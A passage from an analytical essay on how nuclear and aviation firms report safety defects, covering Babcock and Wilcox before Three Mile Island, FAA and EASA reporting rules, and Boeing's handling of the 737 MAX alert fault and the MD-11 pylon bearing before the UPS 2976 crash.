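The accident of 28 March 1979 also began with a loss of feedwater. The relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. This time the operators took more than two hours to discover that the valve was open. They also turned off all four of the large pumps that circulate water through the reactor, whereas the Davis-Besse operators had left two running. The backup feedwater supply was unavailable for the first eight minutes, but neither Kelly nor Dunn thought this clearly decided the outcome.

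Kelly flew to Pennsylvania that day but did not connect the two events, because the information reaching him was too fragmentary. When he later reviewed the graphs, what had happened was obvious to him. Almost a day after the accident, Dunn took his two memos out of his files and put them in his desk drawer.

On 4 April Babcock and Wilcox sent its customers operating instructions that relied heavily on Dunn's second memo. Dunn thought that an NRC bulletin issued within about a week of the accident contained essentially the same rule. The company's instructions told operators to leave the pumps on for twenty minutes. Some customers objected, much as Walters had, that this could make the system solid when nothing was leaking. The company amended the rule on 17 April.

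The flaw that had helped delay the warning for more than a year was therefore fixed in thirteen days. The objection justified improving the instructions but not withholding them, since customers could help correct a rule once they had seen it.

### The 1980 penalty

The NRC's *Notice of Noncompliance* (1980), dated 10 April, accused Babcock and Wilcox of four breaches of Part 21. The first concerned the Kelly and Dunn warning. The NRC held that insufficient operator instructions were themselves a defect, even though every part met its specification, and that the company should have evaluated the defect under its Part 21 procedures. Two others concerned the missing analyses, and the fourth concerned the Michelson report.

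The NRC counted 115 days of violation, from 4 December 1978 to the day of the accident. At $5,000 a day, the penalty would have been $575,000. But the law limited penalties to $25,000 in any 30 days, so the NRC proposed $100,000.

The company denied all four breaches but paid the penalty in full. In *Babcock & Wilcox Reply to NRC Notice of Noncompliance*, Guilbert (1980) explained that contesting it would be slow and expensive, and specified that the cheque was "for Items 2 and 3 only", the items about the missing analyses. The company therefore paid nothing for failing to report Dunn's warning and did not admit that it should have reported it. Stello (1980), replying for the NRC in July, acknowledged the cheque without disputing this condition.

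By then the company had rewritten its procedure to require every employee in the nuclear division to file a form for anything that might have safety implications. It also promised to process safety concerns however they were first raised, so a memo like Dunn's should have led to an evaluation. The new procedure also called for promptly notifying customers of substantial safety hazards, which Part 21 did not require.

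Stello wanted the company to go further and set time limits for evaluations, which Part 21 did not do until 1991. He also asked the company to tell the NRC as soon as a hazard seemed likely to be reportable, so that funding decisions could not delay the report.

Guilbert insisted that a company could not ask its staff for suspicions that nobody had evaluated, and had to rely on individual engineers to tell an open question from a substantial hazard. Kelly and Dunn had not been sending a flood of vague reports, which would have been a burden. Kelly had never suggested sending safety instructions to customers before, and Dunn thought that his unit had written perhaps four or five comparable memos in several years. Kelly had also faced the judgment that Guilbert wanted engineers to make, and had left it to people he thought better qualified.

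### Whether a notice would have prevented the accident

Kelly and Dunn both told the Kemeny Commission that their rules would have made a substantial difference if operators had followed them. Dunn said that there would have been no core damage, only a minor incident. In his deposition he said that leaving the emergency pumps on would have been enough to achieve this, even if the operators had taken just as long to block the open valve. He had an interest in defending his own rule, but the NRC adopted much the same one within days of the accident.

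It is less certain that the operators would have followed Dunn's rule. As Dunn understood it, the plant's emergency procedures already told them to keep the pumps on until the pressure reached 1,600 pounds per square inch, and they had stopped the pumps while the pressure was still below that. If they had treated his rule the same way, he said, it might have made no difference. Kelly at first declined to say that news of Davis-Besse would have helped, because he had thought operators already had the right training.

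A notice that explained the physics would have had a better chance of preventing the accident than one that only added a rule. Operators who knew that a valve stuck open could make the pressurizer level rise would have had reason to distrust the level reading, and perhaps to look for an open valve. Dunn thought the accident could very well have been prevented if the principles behind his concern had been part of the operators' general knowledge.

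In *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* (1980), Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, gave the agency's assessment. He believed that if the NRC had received information as explicit as Dunn's first memo, it would have alerted plant operators and required their procedures to caution against stopping the pumps early. He wrote that this "may have prevented or mitigated" the Three Mile Island accident, but he called the judgment highly subjective and noted that his staff had paid little attention to operating procedures before 1979. He also pointed out that the memos would not have corrected other errors, such as the failure to block the relief valve. According to Dunn's analysis, however, the core could have survived that error if the pumps had stayed on.

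The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that Metropolitan Edison and its parent company, as well as Babcock and Wilcox, had in important cases failed to obtain, analyse or act on safety information, and that the NRC had a similar problem. The Commission also judged that some of the plant's key emergency procedures, including those for leaks and for the pressurizer, were inadequate and could confuse operators.

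An NRC staff member had written an internal memo about misleading pressurizer levels. Dunn considered it almost identical in substance to his own memo, but he knew of no copy that reached Babcock and Wilcox before the accident. Metropolitan Edison later filed a $4 billion claim against the NRC, arguing that the agency's failure to tell it about Davis-Besse had caused the loss. According to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the utility first had to bring its complaint to the NRC itself, which rejected it.

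These failures make it harder to blame the accident on one missing letter, but they do not excuse the supplier. It had investigated Davis-Besse, had a written prediction of core damage, and knew which other plants used its reactors. Its silence also affected how quickly the NRC could act. Denton wrote that the NRC would have given high priority to a formal report from the company or a utility, and much less to the same information without their endorsement. He thought a clear warning from any source a year before the accident would probably have been early enough. If Dunn had seen Hallman's memo in August 1978 and gone to the NRC alone, the agency would have had less than eight months to act.

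## Aircraft makers: reports to the regulator and letters to airlines

Babcock and Wilcox went more than a year without giving its warning to the NRC or its customers. An American aircraft maker must tell its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), within 24 hours of concluding that a defect could cause any of a list of serious failures. The rule does not require it to tell the airlines, but makers usually do so in letters and bulletins. Airlines may decline to follow these, and only the FAA can order an airline to act.

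Suppose the relay supplier also sells to an aircraft maker, which has fitted two relays from the faulty batch in each of 500 airliners. Each airliner has two hydraulic systems that move its flight controls. In each system, one of the relays starts a backup pump if the main pump stops.

### What a maker must report, and when

The duty to report is in section 21.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the FAA first adopted in 1970. (Title 14 has its own Part 21, unrelated to the nuclear one.) The duty applies to firms that hold an FAA approval for a design. The main kind is a *type certificate*, which covers a whole aircraft, engine or propeller. Other approvals cover replacement parts and standard equipment. The relay supplier must report only if it holds one of these approvals. If it just builds relays to the aircraft maker's order, the aircraft maker must report.

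The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) sets two tests. A maker must report a failure, malfunction or defect that it "determines has resulted in" a listed occurrence. It must also report a defect that it determines "could result in" one, if the product has already left its quality system. The second test can cover the relays although no pump has failed. The thirteen listed occurrences are, in outline:

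- fires caused by a faulty system, flammable fluid leaking near an ignition source, toxic gas in the cockpit or cabin, and exhaust faults that damage the engine or nearby parts;
- engine failures, propeller control faults, and structural failure of a propeller or helicopter rotor;
- significant defects in the main structure, abnormal vibration, brake failures, and faults that interfere with normal control of the aircraft; and
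- the complete loss of more than one electrical or hydraulic power system on a flight, or the failure of more than one attitude, airspeed or altitude instrument.

One sticking relay would disable only one hydraulic system, which would not meet the last item on the list. But both systems contain relays from the same batch, so heat could disable both backups on the same flight. Section 21.3 sets no minimum probability, so the maker would find it hard to deny that this "could" cause a listed occurrence. The list is easier to apply than the nuclear test of a "major reduction" in protection, but it may not cover a dangerous fault that nobody thought to include.

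The 24 hours start when the maker determines that the defect is reportable. A report due on a weekend can wait until Monday, and one due on a holiday until the next workday. If the maker's engineers saw the contacts stick on 2 February 2026 and its managers concluded on 4 May that the defect was reportable, the maker would have to tell the FAA by 5 May. A nuclear supplier that reached the same conclusion that day could wait until 13 May. But Section 21.3 doesn't limit how long an aircraft maker may take to decide. If the maker put off its decision until heat tests ended on 28 October, its report would not be due until 29 October. A nuclear supplier waiting for the same tests would have to send the NRC an interim report in May.

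The report must identify the product, the system involved and the nature of the fault, as far as the maker knows them. Unlike the nuclear report, it does not have to list any advice given to customers.

A maker need not report a failure that has already caused a listed occurrence if it determines that improper maintenance or use was to blame, or if someone has already reported the failure to the FAA or under the federal accident-reporting rules. For example, according to the FAA's *Manufacturers Reporting Failures, Malfunctions, or Defects* (2010), a maker has nothing to report if poor maintenance causes an engine to fail and the crew shuts it down safely, but it should report a nut that cracks because of a hidden flaw while a mechanic is tightening it as instructed. A maker also need not report a defect that it catches before the product leaves its quality system.

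The rule also does not cover foreign makers whose products the FAA has approved for import. When the FAA adopted section 21.3, it reasoned that it already received this information from the authorities in the makers' home countries.

Under the maintenance exception, a maker that blames a defect on its customer's maintenance does not have to report it. Airlines, however, must report certain failures and defects to the FAA within 96 hours, according to *FAA Issues InFO on Service Difficulty Reports*, a notice from ARSA, the trade association for aircraft repair firms. The FAA collects these reports in one central system, where its staff could notice that several airlines had the same fault. But they would not learn about the relays this way while the only evidence was in the maker's laboratory.

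### How the maker judges a finding

Section 21.3 leaves the maker to choose who makes the determination. Large makers typically use a safety review board of senior engineers and safety specialists. Staff present test results, service records and an estimate of what the fault could do in flight. The board then decides whether the fault is a safety issue, whether to report it and what to tell airlines.

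The FAA's *AC 21-58* (2024), guidance for makers on managing safety, describes standing committees of senior managers, supported by technical staff, as a common arrangement. It offers a sample matrix for rating a risk by its severity and its likelihood, which runs from "frequent" through "probable", "remote" and "extremely remote" down to "extremely improbable":

| If the outcome would be | The risk is high when it is | The risk is medium when it is | The risk is low when it is |
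|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely remote or likelier | Extremely improbable | – |
| Hazardous | Remote or likelier | Extremely remote or less likely | – |
| Major | Probable or likelier | Remote or extremely remote | Extremely improbable |
| Minor | – | Remote or likelier | Extremely remote or less likely |
| Minimal | – | – | Of any likelihood |

Losing both hydraulic systems could be catastrophic. The risk is high if the board judges the chance "extremely remote" and medium if it judges the chance "extremely improbable". Each maker also decides which ratings it will accept without further action. For example, a firm might accept low risks and require action on the rest.

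A board uses the matrix to decide whether a risk is acceptable, but section 21.3 requires the maker to report any defect that it determines could cause a listed occurrence, even if that occurrence is very unlikely. A board that treats every acceptable risk as unreportable may therefore break the rule without meaning to. It may also misjudge the risk, and the FAA has little chance to correct a judgment it never sees. Boeing, for instance, judged that two defects did not affect safety: a cockpit alert that did not work on many 737 MAX jets, and failed bearings in the MD-11's engine mountings.

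### How the FAA judges it

Once a report arrives, the FAA decides for itself whether an unsafe condition exists and whether it needs to order a correction. A Corrective Action Review Board makes that decision, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*.

For large airliners, FAA engineers use a procedure called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. They estimate how much harm a fault would do across the whole fleet if nobody corrected it, and separately how much danger it poses to a person on a single flight. When the failure rate is constant, the fleet calculation is essentially a multiplication:

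*expected deaths = remaining flights × chance of the failure per flight × chance that the failure causes a crash × deaths per crash*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the 500 airliners each make 2,000 flights a year for another 20 years, or 20 million flights in all. The chance that both main pumps stop and both relays stick is one in 100 million per flight. Half of those failures end in a crash, and each crash kills 150 people. The expected number of deaths is 20,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 × 0.5 × 150 = 15.

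A passenger on any one flight would face a one in 200 million chance of a crash, but over the life of the fleet there would be roughly a one in ten chance of a crash that killed 150 people. The FAA can act on either figure. A high risk per flight may call for grounding aircraft at once, while a high total risk across the fleet may justify a repair over several years.

The estimate is only as accurate as its inputs. If heat makes the relays stick ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the expected toll is 150. The maker usually has the best data on how a part fails, so the FAA's estimate may contain the maker's mistakes.

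### Letters, bulletins and directives

Every airline has a maintenance programme, which sets out the inspections and repairs that each aircraft needs and when. A maker's warning protects passengers only if it changes that programme or the way pilots fly. Airlines receive four main kinds of message:

| Message | Who issues it | Must the airline act? | How it enters the maintenance programme |
|---|---|---|---|
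| Service letter | The maker | No | Airline engineers read it and may change an inspection or a part |
| Service bulletin | The maker | Not unless a directive requires it | Engineers assess it and, if they accept it, write work instructions and schedule the job |
| Alert service bulletin | The maker | Not unless a directive requires it | Engineers assess it in the same way, usually with more urgency |
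| Airworthiness directive | The FAA | Yes, by its deadline | The airline schedules the work and records compliance for each aircraft |

A *service letter* usually gives information or advice. In one, a maker might tell airlines that relays have stuck in tests and suggest checking them at the next scheduled inspection. A *service bulletin* gives detailed instructions for an inspection or modification, including the aircraft affected and the parts needed. Makers use bulletins for various improvements, many unrelated to safety. An *alert service bulletin* covers a matter the maker considers urgent, normally a safety problem.

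An airline can reject any of these. It may have a good reason, such as flying only in cool climates or having already replaced the part, or it may just be putting off an expensive job. The label matters because engineers who receive many bulletins will probably read an alert first. A maker that underestimates a hazard may therefore send the right facts in a form that makes them look routine. Similarly, the licensing staff at Babcock and Wilcox took less notice of a memo than of a formal safety concern.

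An *airworthiness directive* is a legally enforceable rule. According to eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues one when it finds that a product has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. A directive can require inspections, repairs or limits on how the aircraft may fly. It often makes the instructions in a maker's service bulletin compulsory for airlines. Operating an aircraft that does not comply violates federal regulations.

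The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and invites comments before it issues the final version. If the danger is imminent, it can skip this step and notify the registered owners and operators itself by sending them an emergency directive, which they must comply with as soon as they receive it.

A directive also creates duties for the maker. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Required design changes*, the maker must submit a design change if the FAA finds one necessary and asks for it. Once the FAA approves the change, the maker must make the details available to all operators. Makers must also make changes to their maintenance instructions available to anyone legally required to follow them, according to the eCFR. These duties concern the repair, so they give airlines no right to hear about a defect before a repair exists. According to training material from ARSA (2023), a maker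 doesn't have to recall an unsafe product, but must send the FAA its findings or the data needed for a directive.

The FAA's choice between a bulletin and a directive had fatal consequences in the case of the DC-10, a large jet made by McDonnell Douglas. On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open over Windsor, Ontario, because its latches had not closed fully. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold collapsed part of the cabin floor and damaged the control cables beneath it, but the crew managed to land. That month Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, warned his managers in writing that more doors would come open and that aircraft would probably be lost. Convair did not pass the warning on to McDonnell Douglas. Federal accident investigators recommended a safer lock and vents in the cabin floor. The FAA's head, John Shaffer, agreed with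 the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division to rely on service bulletins instead of a directive, and the bulletins did not call for floor vents. On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Factory records listed the door's lock as modified before delivery, but an essential support plate was missing. A directive might not have exposed the false record, but it would have made the repair a legal condition of flying the aircraft.

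### The European rule

In the European Union, the corresponding rule is point 21.A.3A, published by EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. A design holder must report any failure, defect or other occurrence it knows of that "has resulted or may result in an unsafe condition". The EU also has a separate list of reportable occurrences, but EASA warns makers in its guidance not to treat it as complete. A fault that fits none of the thirteen American categories could therefore be reportable in Europe.

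Under European rules, makers must report a possible unsafe condition within 72 hours of identifying it, and sooner if practicable. For an immediate and particularly serious hazard, such as an engine that bursts and damages the aircraft's main structure, EASA expects a call or message at once. Because the 72 hours begin when the maker identifies a mere possibility, a European maker may have to report before an American one has reached its determination. The difference could be small in practice, since EASA accepts in its guidance that a firm usually becomes "aware" of an occurrence when it determines that the event is reportable.

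Within 30 days of the first report, EASA expects European makers to give their latest view on whether the condition is unsafe, the cause if known, and what they plan to do. If the condition is unsafe, they should also show that the aircraft can fly safely until they have a remedy, or that airlines need immediate protective measures. A full analysis should normally follow within three months of the first report, although EASA cautions against rushing a complex one. In the United States, section 21.3 requires a maker to report the results of its investigation only when the FAA asks.

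The European rule also requires a manufacturer that supplies parts to another manufacturer to tell that customer whenever it finds that delivered parts may depart from the approved design. This duty does not cover notices to airlines. If the relay supplier held a European production approval, it would have to tell the aircraft maker about the wrong coating before anyone had judged whether it was dangerous. It would also have to tell the holder of the design approval and help investigate. The 72-hour limit does not apply to these notices between firms. American makers must also have a process for their suppliers to report faulty parts after delivery.

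Under EASA's guidance, a repair firm that cannot judge a suspected design fault refers it to the aircraft maker, which holds the type certificate and the design data. A nuclear supplier that cannot evaluate a deviation instead passes it to the plants that use the part. The aircraft maker can judge the fault better than any airline because it knows more about the design, but airlines may keep flying in the meantime without knowing that a fault is suspected.

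### The 2024 rule on safety management systems

After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered the FAA to require *safety management systems* from aircraft makers. These are company-wide procedures for finding hazards, judging the risk and controlling it. The FAA had required them from airlines since 2015. Its *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to aircraft makers and added a duty to tell other organisations about hazards.

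That duty is in section 5.57. According to eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, an organisation that identifies a hazard in the operating environment must notify any "interfacing person" that, to the best of its knowledge, "could address the hazard or mitigate the risk". Interfacing persons are those that contribute to the safety of the organisation's aviation products and services. A hazard is a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an incident or accident, so the duty can apply before anything has gone wrong. Section 5.57 sets no deadline for this notice.

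Major airlines had to meet the revised rule by 28 May 2025. Charter operators, air tour companies and existing aircraft makers have until 28 May 2027. The rule covers makers that hold both the type certificate and the production certificate for an aircraft, engine or propeller, that produce one under licence, or that license their design to another producer. Foreign makers with only an imported-product certificate are exempt. Many parts suppliers are also exempt but may join a voluntary programme, according to the FAA's *SMS for Design and Manufacturing Organizations* (2024).

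Under the FAA's guidance, Section 5.57 generally does not require a maker to warn its airlines about a dangerous part, even though they could inspect or replace it. The maker must notify "interfacing persons", who are typically suppliers of parts or engineering services. According to the guidance, customers "will not typically" qualify because they do not contribute to the safety of what the maker provides. The aircraft maker with the sticking relays would have to notify the relay supplier, which could correct the coating, but not the airlines carrying passengers on the affected jets.

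Notices under section 5.57 therefore go mostly from customers to suppliers. In the FAA's example, a pilot reports that an aircraft's navigation computer has turned the wrong way on approach to an airport among high terrain. The airline notifies the aircraft maker, which notifies the computer's supplier. The airline and the aircraft maker have then done everything section 5.57 requires, though other airlines may be flying to the same airport with the same computer. When the FAA issued the rule, it described an air ambulance company that finds the terrain warnings in its helicopter are sometimes barely audible. The company must tell the maker of the warning unit but not the other operators that use the unit.

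The FAA explained leaving out customers by reasoning that an air carrier's passengers are not responsible for safe operation. That explanation suits passengers better than airlines, which are responsible for safe operation and also maintain the aircraft. The word "typically" leaves room for exceptions, and other parts of the rule may lead a maker to warn airlines anyway. Makers must develop controls for risks they find unacceptable, and a warning may be the only quick control for an aircraft already in service. In another of the FAA's examples, a maker discovers that workers assembled aircraft with a badly calibrated tool and sends maintenance instructions to every operator. A maker that rates the risk as acceptable has no such reason to warn airlines.

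Companies objected even to this limited duty. GE Aerospace, an engine maker, argued that whoever finds a hazard may not know who can fix it. The Cargo Airline Association feared that compulsory notices would discourage voluntary reports, and several firms worried about trade secrets. The FAA replied that a notice need only describe the hazard, and that firms could remove confidential details or ask the recipient to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It added that in practice the duty covers only organisations that already deal with one another. Recipients must investigate the notices, and senders must keep copies for at least 24 months. A notice does not replace a report under section 21.3.

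The rule also gives engineers another way to raise a concern. Covered companies, except those where a single pilot does all the work, must run a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. A company that holds both the type and production certificates for a product must send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months. If a review board dismissed the sticking relays, an engineer could still report them through this system, and the FAA might see the concern in the next summary.

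## Two Boeing findings judged not to affect safety

In 2007 Boeing decided that a broken bearing in the engine mounting of the MD-11, a three-engined jet, was not a safety issue. Ten years later it reached the same conclusion about a cockpit alert that did not work on most 737 MAX jets. Boeing wrote to airlines about the bearing twice but left out the most worrying evidence, and it did not tell them about the alert problem until after a MAX had crashed.

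### An alert that depended on an optional dial

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wings and the aircraft stalls, losing lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with a sensor on each side of the cockpit. Its computers use the readings for stall warnings, including a "stick shaker" that vibrates the pilots' controls. If the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the message "AOA Disagree" should appear on the flight display to warn the pilots that at least one sensor is wrong.

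Boeing meant the alert to be standard on every MAX, as it had been on the previous generation of 737s since 2006. Airlines could also pay for a dial that showed the angle itself, and fewer than 20 percent of the MAX jets delivered before the first crash had one. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the alert came to depend on the dial.

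A supplier now called Collins Aerospace wrote the display software to Boeing's requirements. In January 2014 a joint review produced a requirement that linked the alert to the dial. Collins later asked for clarification, and in November Boeing specified that the two should be separate. Collins delivered versions with the two separated in early 2015, but Boeing then found another fault. When a sensor gave no valid reading, the display correctly showed a failure flag, but it could also show the alert, based on a comparison with meaningless data. To prevent this, Collins changed the software in July 2015 so that it checked for the dial before showing the alert.

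The change fixed the failure flag but disabled the alert on every aircraft without the dial. Boeing retested the flag, found that it worked, and accepted the software on 29 July. Nobody at the company seems to have noticed that the alert was disabled. In a statement published by ASDNews (2019), Boeing said the software "delivered to Boeing" had linked the alert to the dial. That was accurate, but the statement did not mention that Boeing had tested and accepted the software two years before finding the problem.

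### The 2017 review and the notice Boeing did not send

Airlines began flying the MAX in May 2017, and in August Boeing's tests showed that most of the aircraft had no working alert. Systems engineers, pilots and specialists in crew operations reviewed the problem. They concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe, and that the repair could wait for a software update planned for 2020. A Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf agreed to the delay, but Boeing did not brief the agency itself until after the Lion Air crash in October 2018.

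Boeing justified its judgment in 2019 by saying that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude, attitude and a few other readings that are always displayed. It said that checklists and training rely on those readings, and that the alert only supplemented them and did not call for any specific action by the crew. An alert that doesn't work also doesn't clearly match any of the thirteen occurrences listed in section 21.3, so Boeing could argue that it had nothing to report.

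The aircraft nevertheless did not match their approved design. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Committee in July 2019 that safety regulations did not require the alert. But once Boeing had included the alert in the approved design, it had to work on every MAX the company built. In the terms of the nuclear rules, the missing alert was a deviation that the supplier had evaluated and cleared. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the same deviation for more than a year.

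Some Boeing staff expected the company to tell customers. The problem report of August 2017 included a reminder to explain how Boeing would inform operators. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an employee wrote to a colleague on 5 October that "we need a bulletin" to let pilots know "what they may be missing". The colleague preferred a Fleet Team Digest, which Boeing uses to tell airlines about problems in service, on the grounds that the fault was not a safety issue and pilots had no procedure for dealing with it. Boeing prepared the digest but never sent it. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told a hearing in October 2019, "I am not sure why we didn't notify the customers of that."

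The two employees disagreed only about the form of the notice. As with Dunn's warning at Babcock and Wilcox, staff thought the message was worth sending, but it stayed inside the company, and no one has identified a decision to withhold it.

Meanwhile, Boeing's manuals still described a working alert. The manual it issued for Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, on 16 August 2018 included a picture of the message and explained when it would appear. By the time of the crash, about 200 of the roughly 250 MAX jets in service had no working alert. A pilot who trusted the manual could take the absence of the message as a sign that the sensors agreed.

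### Lion Air and the second review

On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished left sensor to a Lion Air MAX. Its readings were off by 21 degrees, but the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker ran throughout and warnings about airspeed and altitude appeared. MCAS, software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading, also activated. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew cut power to the motor moving the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain reported a problem but did not mention the stick shaker or the switched-off motor. The next day the aircraft took off with the same sensor and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

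An error of 21 degrees was about twice the alert's threshold, so a working alert should have appeared on the flight to Jakarta. Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the lack of an alert contributed to the crew lacking valid information and being less aware of what was happening. The Committee's staff thought the alert might also have led mechanics to the faulty sensor before the next flight.

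This evidence does not establish that the missing alert caused the crash. The alert would not have told pilots what MCAS was or how to stop it, and Boeing had not told most MAX pilots that MCAS existed. The repair shop that supplied the sensor and the mechanics who installed it had also missed the sensor's error. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX that crashed in March 2019 also had false sensor data and no working alert, but by then Boeing had published a partial correction.

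That correction came in a bulletin to pilots on 6 November 2018. The bulletin listed the alert as one sign of a bad sensor "if the AOA indicator option is installed". A careful reader could infer that an aircraft without the indicator had no alert, but the phrase contained no mention of the mistake in the airlines' manuals. Boeing made its first public statement devoted to the alert in May 2019, after press reports about it.

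On 6 December 2018 Boeing's Safety Review Board looked at the safety question again. It considered how pilots would recognise and respond to a disagreement between the sensors if the cockpit display did not show one, and concluded that the missing alert "was not a safety issue". Boeing gave the FAA this conclusion and its analysis. In February 2019 the FAA told Boeing that the FAA's own Corrective Action Review Board had found no unsafe condition. That May the FAA publicly described the issue as low risk, but added that earlier communication from Boeing to airlines would have helped to reduce or eliminate possible confusion.

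The FAA's agreement counts in Boeing's favour, though less than an independent study would, because the agency had Boeing's analysis. It does not justify Boeing's silence. The 2017 reviewers had considered whether a MAX could fly safely without the alert, but even if it could, airlines needed to know that their manuals were wrong. At least one airline had thought the information useful, since Boeing had added the alert to the earlier 737 at a customer's request. A short message would have let airlines correct their manuals and perhaps warn mechanics not to treat the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing was wrong.

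The safety judgment also rested on a narrow comparison. Boeing's public explanation compared the alert with the other cockpit displays and did not mention MCAS. A faulty sensor could do more harm on a MAX than on an older 737 because it could make MCAS push the nose down. Boeing documents from 2015 onwards recorded that an unwanted MCAS activation could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme told the Committee's staff that they had not known of this finding, so the people who reviewed the alert may not have known either. Engineers familiar with those documents could have asked the reviewers to consider the alert and MCAS together.

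### The bearing in the MD-11's engine mounting

Each wing engine on an MD-11 hangs from a structure called a pylon. Two *lugs*, metal fittings with a hole through each, connect the rear of the pylon to the wing. The lugs sit one in front of the other and share a spherical bearing, a ball inside a steel ring called a *race*. A bolt through the ball attaches the lugs to a fitting on the wing. The bearing helps spread the load evenly, according to Claims Journal (2026).

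On 4 November 2025 UPS Flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter bound for Honolulu, took off from Louisville, Kentucky. Just as its nose lifted, both lugs behind the left engine broke, and the engine and pylon tore away. The aircraft climbed to about 30 feet and crashed into an industrial area. Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*, said the crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later. Another 23 people were injured. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates air accidents.

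The NTSB's laboratory found the race broken into a front and a rear half. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, published in January 2026, fatigue cracks, which grow as a part is repeatedly loaded, had started all the way round a groove on the inside of the race and spread outwards. Once a race has split, its halves can slide apart and stick out beyond the lugs. The lugs may then be loaded unevenly, and they can bend or crack.

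### Ten earlier failures

The NTSB found ten earlier failures of this bearing on other MD-11s. Operators and repair firms had reported five only to Boeing, two only to the FAA, two to both and one to neither, according to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), an account of the NTSB's hearing that May.

The first report reached Boeing in 2002. A bearing race had broken in half and the front lug was bent, leaving a gap of about a thirtieth of an inch between the tops of the lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and the whole mounting at the next major overhaul. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the case through its formal safety process.

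In August 2007 FedEx reported another broken bearing race to the FAA. Boeing approved the replacement, but there is no evidence that it knew the old bearing had broken. A month later a repair firm found a broken race and a cracked lug on another operator's aircraft, which had made only 6,058 flights. The crack was too large to smooth away, so Boeing recommended replacing the whole mounting.

This time Boeing's internal safety review board considered the case. It told the FAA that the problem was "not a safety issue" because a bearing failure "will not cause the lug joint failure". (Boeing's later filing, as reported in the press, dates its review to 2008.) The board gave three reasons, and there was evidence against each of them:

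| What the board assumed | Evidence that could have corrected it |
|---|---|
| A crack in a lug would hardly grow | Mechanics had just found a lug with a crack too large to smooth away after 6,058 flights |
| If one lug broke, the other would hold | Both lugs held the same bearing, so one broken race could damage both |
| Mechanics would look at the mounting every 30 months and find any problem | UPS came to schedule both of its visual inspections at 72-month intervals |

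The second assumption mattered most. Each lug was supposed to back up the other, but a single broken part could weaken both. David Springer, a senior engineering director at UPS, testified that broken races had been damaging both the front and rear lugs. The two relays from one faulty batch, fitted in separate hydraulic systems, would create the same kind of risk.

As for the third assumption, the last two visual inspections of the crashed aircraft's pylon both took place in 2021, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, a report on the first day of the hearing. Mechanics lubricated the area in October 2025, the month before the crash. Whenever it reviewed the bearing, Boeing could have asked airlines for their maintenance schedules to check whether its 30-month figure was realistic.

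It is not clear how much the board knew about the cracked lug. Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser, testified that news of an actual crack had not reached the formal safety process, and that the decision "might very well have been different" if it had. Clifford Law Offices' *NTSB Hearings Reveal Boeing's Failure to Advise of Pylon Issues* (2026) states that the board recognised that an undetected bearing failure could damage the lugs. The firm is working on the crash, so it is not a neutral source. Both accounts can be true, because engineers can calculate how a possible crack would grow without knowing that mechanics have found a real one. Boeing had the information either way, since its own staff had advised on the repair.

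### Two letters that left out the lugs

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and wrote to operators in May 2008, choosing a service letter instead of a bulletin. In the letter, Boeing described one failure and did not mention that the lug had cracked. According to Aviation Week, Boeing also described existing inspections as "sufficient" to detect a complete failure of the race.

Within nine months Boeing received three more reports of problems with the bearing. It treated one, about a UPS aircraft, as an extension of the 2007 case. In another, the lugs were deformed, much as in 2002, but a test found no cracks.

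Boeing issued a revised letter on 7 February 2011. According to the NTSB's summary, Boeing informed operators of four failures on three aircraft, all of which had begun at the groove. Boeing had determined that such a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". It referred operators to a new check for a race sticking out beyond the lugs, to be made during visual inspections normally carried out every 60 months. It recommended replacing bearings that were no longer fit for use with the redesigned one, but did not prohibit fitting another of the old design.

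This letter did not mention damage to the lugs either. Boeing had received five reports by early 2009, counting the one from 2002, so the letter also seems to have left out at least one earlier case. An airline engineer reading it could learn that the race sometimes broke, but not that broken races had already bent or cracked the parts holding the engine on. Without that fact, the engineer had little reason to question Boeing's judgment.

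### Why UPS did not adopt the new inspection

UPS reviewed both letters and updated its maintenance manual, but did not change its maintenance programme. Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026) reported the two reasons UPS gave in its July 2026 filing with the NTSB: Boeing had written that the issue did not affect the safety of flight, and Boeing had never added the new check to its Maintenance Planning Document.

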